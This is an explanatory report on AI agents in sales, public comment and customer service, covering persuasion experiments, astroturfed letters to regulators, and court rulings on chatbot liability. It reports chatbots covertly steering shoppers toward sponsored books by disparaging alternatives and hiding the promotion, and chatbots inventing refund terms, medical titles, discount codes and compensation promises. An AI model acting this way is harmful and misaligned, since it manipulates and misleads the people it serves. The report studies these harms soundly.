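Tannenbaum's paper is careless in places. His plan counted Javo as a match for staff if it did no more than 10% worse, but the results section uses 7%. Javo meets both thresholds. The plan also called for subtracting refunds made up to 30 October, but the paper came out that month, so its sales figures may not account for all of them.

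The revenue figures are harder to explain. Tannenbaum reports that Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, and by 16.9% compared with the rival agent. Taken together, these imply that the rival lost the sites money:

revenue with rival agent ÷ revenue with no agent = 1.100 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94

A chatbot could lower revenue by 6%, but that would be surprising, because a much older one raised sales at the retailer Fang and colleagues studied.

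Only about 8% of visitors wrote to either agent, and everyone else saw the same thing in both groups. On the assumptions Tannenbaum used to plan the trial, those 8% would account for about 29% of sales. Javo converted 21.6% more of them than the rival did, which should raise total sales by about 6%, well short of 16.9%. Larger orders from Javo's customers could explain some of the difference. Still, another team should repeat the trial before a shop replaces its staff based on the result.

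### When the chatbot has a favourite

So far, these trials have measured whether AI gets people to do what a company wants. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether AI can change which product people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. The software randomly marked one in five books on offer as sponsored.

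The researchers tried five versions. In two of them, the search page or chatbot simply put sponsored books first. In the other three, they told the chatbot to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. Afterwards, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Their score for spotting promotion was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

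| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chat by itself made little difference, and the small gap between the first two rows could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, compared with search. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. Results did not differ significantly among the five language models tested, each from a different developer, so a shopper could not avoid the problem by choosing a better-known model.

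Labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. By a standard calculation, the true effect could range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Labels may help somewhat, but even a drop of 12 points would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. A shopper can skip an advertisement on a search page because it is a separate item, but in a conversation the chatbot that recommends the sponsored book also describes all the others.

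Those descriptions seem to have strongly influenced people's choices. The chatbot praised sponsored books, but it also attached caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. Making the alternatives less appealing in these ways predicted people's choices more strongly than any form of praise did. The researchers did not randomise the tactics, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. The chatbot rarely made things up, so a shop that checked its agent's messages only for false statements would miss most of this steering.

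### Is a sale good for the customer?

Companies usually judge sales agents by conversion, the share of people who buy. Conversion rises when an agent helps someone find a jacket that fits, but also when the agent talks them out of waiting for a better one or directs them to whichever jacket earns the shop most. Companies can't tell from sales figures alone which of these an agent is doing.

Fang and colleagues looked for signs of regret by tracking returns for a year. Returns did not rise for any of the four uses with data, and they fell by 3.9% for the AI-written descriptions and 11.4% for the notifications. Customers who had used the chatbot gave slightly better ratings, though that could be chance. This is fairly good evidence that the AI did not mislead many people about what they were buying. It is weaker evidence that the AI did not steer them, because a customer who never hears about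 a cheaper or better product has no reason to return the one they bought. The platform kept the chat transcripts confidential, so the researchers could not check what the chatbot had told people.

The AI raised sales most among less experienced shoppers. Fang and colleagues think these shoppers benefit more from help because they have more trouble finding and judging products. These shoppers may also be easier to persuade, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

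Tannenbaum reports that Javo did not increase returns or complaints, and that auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages. The audit could catch an invented discount or a false claim that only two rooms were left, but not an agent that recommends the more expensive of two hotels and says only true things about it.

The Chinese lender measured success by repayment. A borrower who pays sooner avoids late fees and damage to their credit record, but one who borrows from relatives to do so, as the AI sometimes suggested, may end up worse off. Choi and colleagues had records of payments to the lender but not of the borrowers' other debts, so their results show that people were better than the AI at collecting money, but not whether borrowers were better off talking to a person.

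Salvi and colleagues' experiment is the only one of the four that can isolate steering. The software picked sponsored books at random, so they were no more likely to suit a reader than the other books on offer. The 39-point difference between the persuasive chatbot and search therefore measures how many people chose a sponsored book because the chatbot promoted it, not because it found them a better book.

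How much this harmed them is less clear. The researchers let participants give up their book for $1, and about a third kept it in every group, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created genuine conviction. But the choice only tested whether participants valued their book at more than a dollar, not whether another would have suited them better. Most who had chosen to keep their book still did so after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, but the share fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

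The stakes were also low, since participants were choosing an e-book they expected to get for free. People might resist more when spending their own money on a sofa or a pension, or they might rely on the chatbot more because those choices are harder. A shop could find out by randomly choosing which of several similar products its agent promotes, then tracking what customers paid, what they returned and whether they shopped there again. None of the three field trials did this.

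## What happens when letters to officials, and the replies, are automated?

AI can now write letters to officials, and it can write the officials' replies too. An official who receives a thousand letters has to work out what they show about public opinion, which depends on whether real people wrote them or at least agreed to send them.

### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether American state legislators would treat machine-written letters as real. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. The researchers used these to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, to write more. They emailed 32,398 letters, some written by students and others by GPT-3, to about 7,200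 legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply.

Legislators replied to GPT-3's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to letters written by people. The reply rates were almost identical for gun control and health policy. GPT-3's letters had a slightly higher reply rate on education, though that could be chance, and a rate about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

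Some letters contained mistakes that could reveal AI had written them. One introduced its writer as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter". Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that a puzzled recipient wrote back to ask whether the name was really Rebecca. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so repeating the experiment would probably show a smaller gap, if any.

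A reply shows that an office considered a letter worth answering, but not that the letter changed anyone's position. Each legislator received only four or five of the letters, so the experiment didn't test how officials respond to thousands at once.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments.

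The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. This possible link doesn't show that the gas company paid for the campaign.

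It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that it had not, although clients use AI to write emails in other campaigns. He would not explain how the company had produced the emails, citing confidentiality agreements.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the named senders to find out whether they had agreed, and got five answers. Two people confirmed sending a letter, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were typical, by a standard calculation the share of senders who were unaware could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They may well not have been typical, since people who find their names on letters they didn't write have more reason to answer. Estimating the share to within about 10 percentage points would take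 around 100 answers, which at the same response rate would mean contacting about 3,400 people.

Clevinger suggested that the three might have forgotten sending the letters. That is possible, but if people can forget a letter within a year of sending it, the letter is not much evidence that they felt strongly about gas heaters.

Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but the board was under other pressure too. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a federal prosecutor had warned that he would go to court to challenge any penalties on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the board's meeting, many of them worried about costs. The rules would have passed if two members had voted differently, and nobody has shown that the emails decided two votes.

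The board sent the rules back to a committee, with no date for reconsidering them. In March 2026, the agency's executive officer said it was considering a "more aggressive" check of the comments and, in the longer term, a secure website for submitting them. Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote.

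### Eighty-five letters in the Bay Area

A much smaller campaign targeted a rule that will phase out gas water heaters around San Francisco. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 letters to the Bay Area Air District, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for them. The San Francisco Chronicle contacted ten people whose names were on letters, and all ten said they had not written them, according to *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The Council denied that AI was used.

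Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not say what the money was for, and Takemura dates the emails to 2025, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded them.

In November 2026, the district's board delayed the rule by a year, to January 2028, and exempted low-income owners and homes where electric heaters would be hard to install (Bay Area Air District, *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments*, 2026). The board's chair said members had "raised real questions about cost" in May. They might have done so without any letters, since the costs were real. But at an agency that usually hears from few people, even 85 letters can look like widespread local opposition.

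### Why volume stops being evidence

Writing to a regulator used to take perhaps half an hour, so people who did it probably cared about the subject. That effort is what gave the number of letters some value as evidence. How much value depends on how much likelier a flood of letters is when the public really objects:

strength of evidence = chance of 20,000 letters if most residents object ÷ chance of 20,000 letters if few do

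Suppose the chance of 20,000 letters arriving is 50% if most residents object and 1% if they don't. The letters are then 50 times likelier if most residents object, and a board member who had no idea either way should become 98% sure that they do. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that some company will pay for 20,000 letters regardless of what residents think. The two chances rise to 75% and about 50%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the board member should be only 60% sure. The regulator has received the same number of letters, but they are now better evidence of who had a reason to pay for them.

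This can happen even if nobody forges anything. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". If 4% of them agreed to send a letter, that would produce 20,000 genuine letters from about 0.1% of the district's residents. Most of the senders might never have thought of writing without the campaign.

The problem predates AI. In the same dispute, LAist found that a consultant working for BizFed, a business federation, had drafted letters that several cities sent almost word for word. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its rules for internet providers. A campaign on one side generated more than 8 million of them, and a college student on the other side used a script to generate 7 million.

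Duplicates exposed that flood of comments. Kreps and Kriner note that only 6% were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. A language model can write each letter differently at almost no cost, so regulators can no longer find a campaign just by searching for duplicates. But if CiviClick's denial is true, a campaign can still overwhelm a regulator without AI.

### People who would not otherwise write

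The effort of writing a letter also kept some people who cared from writing. A parent with two jobs or someone who struggles with written English may feel more strongly about a $500 fee than a retired lawyer, but the lawyer is more likely to write. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, says AI tools that help people draft comments or prepare testimony may be especially valuable to those who face barriers, including people with disabilities.

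Objector, a British service, scans a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them as high, medium or low impact, and writes the objection letter and a speech for the planning committee. Its founders built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing plans for a building near their home. Developers already pay consultants to argue their side, so giving neighbours similar help could make the process fairer. But if many people use Objector, councils will have far more objections to read, and some may be on grounds that the neighbours didn't care about until the software found them.

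AI authorship isn't a good reason to dismiss a letter. A person who tells a chatbot what they think and approves the result has expressed a view. Clicking "send" on a letter prepared by a campaign is roughly like signing a petition. But someone whose name is used without their knowledge hasn't expressed a view, even if a human wrote the letter.

### When the office automates its replies

When letters take little effort to produce, officials also have a reason to automate their replies. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes a handful of staff trying to keep up with emails, calls, faxes, letters and social media. It discusses two experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch (2023) and concludes that generative AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive.

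An automated reply can mislead people into thinking that someone read their letter. When a letter about a hospital closure gets an answer that mentions the writer's mother by name, the writer will reasonably assume that someone in the office read about her, but software can produce that answer even if nobody has read the letter. Stanford HAI, in its summary of Kreps's research, says the findings point to the importance of disclosure and of keeping a person involved. Automated answers to staff complaints or investors' letters could mislead people in the same way.

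Sorting mail by machine is easier to defend, because an office that can't read everything has to choose what to read. But software that files each letter as "for" or "against" gives the legislator a count, which is unreliable now that letters take so little effort to produce. It may also discard details that could still be useful, such as a plumber's explanation of why a heater won't fit.

Personal replies can also expose fakes. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails, sent through CiviClick, that appeared to come from constituents who supported a gas pipeline. The constituents said they had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. If software had replied for the commissioners, someone would still have had to notice the confused responses.

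### California's law against fake participants

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1159 on 30 September 2026, after it passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). The law bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person has contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). It also establishes that an AI system is not a "person" with rights under the state's public records, open meetings and rule-making laws. Agencies therefore don't have to answer an AI system's records request within ten days or give it three minutes to speak at a school board meeting. The law does not regulate how agencies use AI in their own replies.

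People may still use AI for their own letters, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". That protects someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter, but the law sets no numerical limit.

The ban applies only if someone used AI, and the organisers of both the Los Angeles and Bay Area campaigns deny using it. If they are telling the truth, the ban would not have covered either of the campaigns that prompted it, even if every sender's name was forged. Other laws against fraud or identity theft might have applied. CiviClick supports the bill and says it already complies.

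Agencies may also struggle to prove that AI wrote a letter. The law lets them use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide, but according to the committee's analysis, those tools cover images, audio and video. They would help detect a fake speaker on a video call but not an AI-written email. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would create barriers to participation without doing much about fraud.

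### Checking senders, sampling residents and counting arguments

Identity checks address forgery whether or not AI was involved. An agency could email each named sender a link and count only the letters they confirm, although a determined campaign could supply email addresses it controls. Requiring proof of residence through a website would make forgery harder, but it would deter people who lack documents or don't want the government to have a record of their views. Neither check would make the number of letters as informative as it used to be, because a campaign can still find 20,000 real people willing to click.

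An agency that wants to know how many residents oppose a rule can poll a random sample. Answers from 1,000 people would estimate the share to within about 3 percentage points, even in a district of 17 million. A set of 20,000 letters can't establish that share, because the writers chose to write or were chosen by a campaign. Kreps and Kriner also recommend polls, along with more frequent town meetings. Many people in a poll will never have thought about water heaters, while those who give up an evening for a meeting probably care a lot but may not be typical.

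Agencies can also count arguments instead of letters. If 20,000 emails contained six different objections, staff would investigate six, and give an objection raised once the same scrutiny as one raised 5,000 times. Many letters in the Los Angeles dispute wrongly called the rules a "ban" on gas heaters, and staff would need to correct that error only once. A single well-documented letter, no matter who paid for it, could justify a change like the Bay Area's exemption for homes with electrical panels below 100 amps.

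A language model can invent plausible objections as easily as it can reword one, so staff might have to check hundreds of technical claims instead of a few. Counting distinct arguments also suits the staff who draft a rule better than the elected members who vote on it. A member may reasonably care that most voters hate a surcharge, even if their reasons are poor, and would learn more about that from a poll than from letters.

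## Who is legally answerable to a customer for what the system says?

Suppose a shop gives refunds only within 14 days. Its AI agent tells a customer who is considering a £300 coat that she has 60 days, so she buys it. She sends it back after 40 days, and the shop refuses a refund. Her best claim is usually against the shop, which may be able to recover some of the money from the vendor that built the agent. The developer of the underlying language model is the hardest of the three to hold liable.

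### The airline that disowned its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a promise like this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares that day. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

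The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, this argument would also have freed it from responsibility for what its human staff tell customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are Rivers' summary of the airline's position, although a news report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) presents them as the airline's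 own.

Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms also failed, because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

The award was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost:

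C$1,630.36 − C$979.48 = C$650.88

Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. The two figures used to calculate the damages each seem to contain a C$10 error in Air Canada's favour. The ticket prices listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, and the taxes and fares to C$969.48, which would make the damages C$670.88 rather than C$650.88.

The decision is weak authority for other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. Nobody therefore tested a defence that a better-prepared company might have tried, namely that it had checked its chatbot carefully and the error occurred anyway. The tribunal also did not have to decide two questions that Low (2024) raised in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an exchange between law academics: whether the missing terms included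 an entire agreement clause, which says that only the written contract counts, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer.

### What courts have decided since

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany examined the arguments more thoroughly and ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When someone asked Aesthetify's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes and offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and two of the titles the chatbot gave them in later answers do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment.

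Aesthetify said the chatbot used only the company's web pages and answers to common questions, none of which contained these claims. If so, the chatbot invented the titles despite having the kind of knowledge base that vendors of campaign agents describe as a safeguard.

Aesthetify argued that its chatbot acted autonomously and that nobody could reconstruct why it had given a particular answer. The court held that the answers were still the company's own commercial conduct, because the company had chosen to put the chatbot on its site and could control how it responded. After the complaint, Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers by adding a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist.

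The court thought this error was foreseeable, since people considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know who is qualified. A shop should similarly expect questions about refunds. Anticipating every error a chatbot might make is still much harder than blocking one after someone has pointed it out. But foreseeability was only a fallback argument, because the court had already held that the chatbot's words were the company's own.

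Aesthetify also said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and that customers know AI makes mistakes. The court held the company responsible for its contractor's work. It found that customers don't generally expect to have to check a chatbot's answers, and pointed out that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it thought people distrusted them. The judges left open whether the result would change if a user had provoked the false answer with leading questions.

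The ruling was not final as of June and could still be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A user had asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, the system promised to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the system later said it would pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400), and the user claimed nearly 10,000 yuan. The court dismissed the claim because an AI system can't make a legally binding promise by itself, the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company, and the false information had not affected the user's decisions.

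The Canadian and Chinese results are fairly easy to reconcile. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares, and Moffatt spent money because of its answer. The Chinese system was a general assistant talking about somebody else's university, and its user had lost nothing. A Chinese shop could still cite the reasoning about authority against the woman with the coat, but she would answer that the shop installed its agent to deal with questions like hers.

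American courts had apparently not decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The law firm suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, under which a company answers for its chatbot's statements even if it was not careless. The Canadian and German rulings partly support this. However, the Canadian tribunal required carelessness, although it inferred this from little more than the error itself.

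### Did the agent make a binding promise?

Moffatt's claim was about a misleading statement, but the woman with the coat might do better to claim that the shop broke a contract. The tribunal described the usual damages for misrepresentation as the price paid minus the market value. If the coat was worth the £300 she paid, she would get no damages, although some courts could undo the sale instead. In a contract claim, she would seek the £300 refund that the agent promised in return for the coat.

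If the agent had promised her the refund only after she bought the coat, she could not say she bought it because of the promise. In common-law countries such as England, a promise also usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, and by then she would already have paid.

If the promise came before the sale, she has to show that it became part of the contract. The lack of human involvement is not a serious obstacle. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a person can form a contract with a company by dealing with its "electronic agent", a program that acts without anyone reviewing each step. But the Act doesn't settle whether a particular message was a promise, or whether it overrides the returns policy on the shop's website.

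If a human clerk had promised her 60 days, she could also rely on apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a business is bound by what someone agrees to on its behalf if it led customers to reasonably believe that person could speak for it. This holds even if the business had privately told the clerk not to make the promise, and a customer at a refund desk doesn't have to check the clerk's instructions.

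Apparent authority is harder to apply to an AI agent because agency law traditionally requires the agent to be a person. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons thought Air Canada's argument drew on the rules on employers' liability for their staff. The tribunal avoided the problem by treating the chatbot as part of the website. A court could instead apply apparent authority by analogy. Under either approach, it would probably ask whether the shop gave the customer good reason to trust the answer.

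Some customers have no such reason. Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服傳「自作主張」生成兩折優惠 英國小店取消訂單 恐陷入法律糾紛* (2026) recounts a Reddit post by the owner of a small British business, which nobody appears to have verified. A customer reportedly spent an hour praising the shop's chatbot for its arithmetic and asking about discounts on a hypothetical order. The chatbot invented a code for 25% off, then one for 80% off, and the customer used the second on an order worth more than £8,000. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the money, and the customer threatened to bring a small claim.

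That customer would have a much weaker case than the woman with the coat. Someone who has to coax a chatbot for an hour to get 80% off has good reason to suspect that the shop never agreed to the discount, and a buyer usually can't enforce an offer they know is a mistake. Someone who asks an ordinary question about returns has no such reason to doubt the answer.

### California removes one defence

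Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The wording covers the system's developer and vendor as well as the shop using it.

TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The law addresses this by letting defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the coat case, the shop could still argue:

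- **Causation:** the customer had read the 14-day policy and would have bought the coat anyway.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody could have expected the agent to give that answer, perhaps because the customer had manipulated it.
- **Others' fault:** the vendor connected the agent to the wrong returns policy.

She would still have to prove everything else her claim requires. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by arguing that an AI acted on its own, so the law bars an argument that was already failing. The law may still save customers some time and legal costs, and deter companies from trying the argument on people who have no lawyer.

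### Britain treats the agent like an employee

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued guidance in March 2026 that a business is as responsible under consumer law for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The regulator expects the business to test the agent before using it, have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and correct problems quickly. A business that buys an agent must also check that the supplier has trained it properly.

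A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate customers as well as pay a fine. The maximum fine is 10% of turnover, or £500,000 for a shop with a turnover of £5 million. A single wrong answer that the shop promptly corrects is unlikely to cost nearly that much. But the maximum depends on the size of the business rather than on how many customers sue, so the threat of a fine can matter even when each customer has lost very little.

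The guidance is the regulator's account of the law, and a court could disagree with parts of it. The regulator also might not pursue a particular complaint, so the woman with the coat may still have to bring her own claim.

### Can the shop make the vendor pay?

If the shop has to refund the customer, it can try to recover the money from the vendor. Its chances depend mostly on their contract and on what went wrong. The shop is at fault if it gave the agent an out-of-date returns policy, and the vendor is clearly at fault if its software retrieved another shop's policy. The hardest case is when the model received the correct policy and still wrote "60 days". The vendor may then reply that every language model makes such mistakes and that it warned the shop of this in the contract.

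Software contracts often limit what the supplier has to pay, for instance to one year's fees. Suppose the shop pays its vendor £500 a month and the contract contains such a cap. The agent gives the same wrong answer to 200 customers, and each returns a £300 coat:

refunds = 200 × £300 = £60,000

most the vendor has to pay = 12 × £500 = £6,000

The shop gets back 200 coats it may struggle to sell, and at most a tenth of the money, even if the vendor caused the whole problem. A large retailer could negotiate a higher cap, but a small one will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The vendor may have accepted similar terms from the developer.

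Businesses can insure against some of this liability. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Lloyd's of London, through a startup called Armilla, began offering policies in May 2025 that cover claims by customers and others harmed by a faulty AI product. These policies suggest that insurers expect businesses to face such claims, but they don't show how often businesses will lose.

### Can anyone reach the developer?

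The woman with the coat has no contract with the language model's developer, and probably doesn't know which company it is. She could sue for negligence, but common-law courts are generally reluctant to make a company compensate a stranger for purely financial loss.

Two German courts have ruled against AI companies over false claims their systems made. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. A Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). But in both cases the AI company ran the service itself, and the false claims were about the organisations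 that complained. The rulings don't show that a customer could recover £300 from the developer of a model that a vendor used to build a shop's agent.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that its manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which could include the developer of a model inside a shop's agent.

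However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. If a photo service's agent wrongly deleted a customer's family pictures, she might have a claim. A refused refund is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover, so a customer seeking one would have to rely on other national laws.

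The result is similar under Chinese law, though the legal reasoning differs. According to Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, the court classified generative AI as a service, so strict product liability did not apply and the user had to prove fault. Liang adds that developers have so far defended such claims successfully when they could show clear warnings and reasonable technical safeguards.

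### Claims too small to bring

Even a customer with a good case may not think it is worth pursuing. Moffatt waited 15 months from booking the flights to get an order for C$812.02, and many people would give up sooner over a £300 coat.

Moffatt also had a screenshot. Without one, the customer may have no proof of what an agent told her, and asking it the same question again may produce a different answer. A customer who talks to an AI agent by phone can't take a screenshot. The shop or its vendor may have a transcript, but she may have to start a claim to get it, and they may have deleted it by then. A tribunal can hold missing evidence against a company, as the Canadian one did when Air Canada failed to show what a bereavement fare would have cost, but this helps only customers who get that far.

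When few customers make claims, the shop is under little pressure to fix its agent. Suppose the agent misleads 1,000 customers, the shop refuses each a £300 refund, and 2% of them sue and win. The shop pays £6,000 and keeps £294,000 before legal costs, so leaving the agent as it was is still cheaper than fixing it, even though every customer who sued won.

Consumer associations and regulators can act without waiting for customers to sue. In the Aesthetify case, the association did not have to find a patient who had lost money. It won an order backed by a penalty of up to €250,000 for each further breach, which gives the company a strong reason to keep its chatbot accurate. But the only compensation was €260 for the association's warning letter, and anyone who chose the clinic because of the false titles would have to bring a separate claim.

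Customers may also settle more disputes out of court if they can reach an employee. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect chatbot customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back. The woman with the coat could then show her screenshot to an employee, though the employee might still tell her that the limit is 14 days.

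## What rules protect voters?

A voter misled by an AI agent usually has less recourse than a misled customer. A campaign's agent might tell a man that its candidate fought to keep the local hospital open, when she voted to close it. If he votes for her and learns the truth a week later, he has no purchase to cancel and no financial loss to claim.

Consumer law rarely protects voters, because it covers businesses selling to consumers, and a campaign asking for votes is not selling anything. In the United States, the First Amendment also protects much false political speech. In 2016, for example, a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law against false statements about candidates. A candidate can sue over a lie that damages her reputation, but this does not help voters who believed a lie that made a candidate look better.

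The harm is also spread over many people. If a false claim wins 16 votes in a race decided by 5,000, the claim did not change the result. Even when a lie could have changed the result, courts rarely order a new election. A British court ordered one in 2010, after finding that Phil Woolas, who had won by 103 votes, had knowingly made false statements about his opponent. But the law he broke covers only claims about a candidate's personal character or conduct, so a lie about a hospital would not have broken it.

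Most rules that protect voters govern how a campaign sends a message, who pays for it and whose data the campaign uses, but few require the message to be true.

### AI voices need consent

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts American phone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. The ruling only applies the existing restrictions to these voices, according to JD Supra, although the FCC (2024) announced that it had made them illegal in robocalls. A campaign can still call a cellphone with an AI voice if the person has agreed to such calls. It needs that consent even if an employee is on the line operating the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*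 (2024).

*What Political Callers and Texters Need to Know about the TCPA* explains that a voter who gives a campaign their number has generally consented to being contacted, but a campaign that gets the number elsewhere has no such consent. A campaign can therefore use an AI phone agent to call its own volunteers more easily than the undecided voters it most wants to reach.

Anyone who makes an illegal call is liable for it, as is a consultant or campaign that has a vendor make it. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Under a June 2025 Supreme Court decision, judges in these lawsuits no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the Act. A campaign could argue that a conversational AI voice isn't "artificial", though it would probably struggle to win.

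### Texts mostly escape the consent rule

The 2024 ruling doesn't cover texts because they have no voice. The rules for texts depend on whether the sender used an autodialer, which the Act defines as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them, as quoted in the FCC's *In the Matter of P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020). According to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*, political texts require consent if they are autodialed but not if they are sent manually.

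The 2020 ruling helped campaigns that use peer-to-peer texting, in which a person sends each message. *FCC Decision On P2P Texting Analysis*, which Raney wrote for the political consultants' trade association, concluded that these texts need no prior consent. That gives campaigns a legal reason to have a person send the first text, and Eric Wilson says in *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* that they almost always do.

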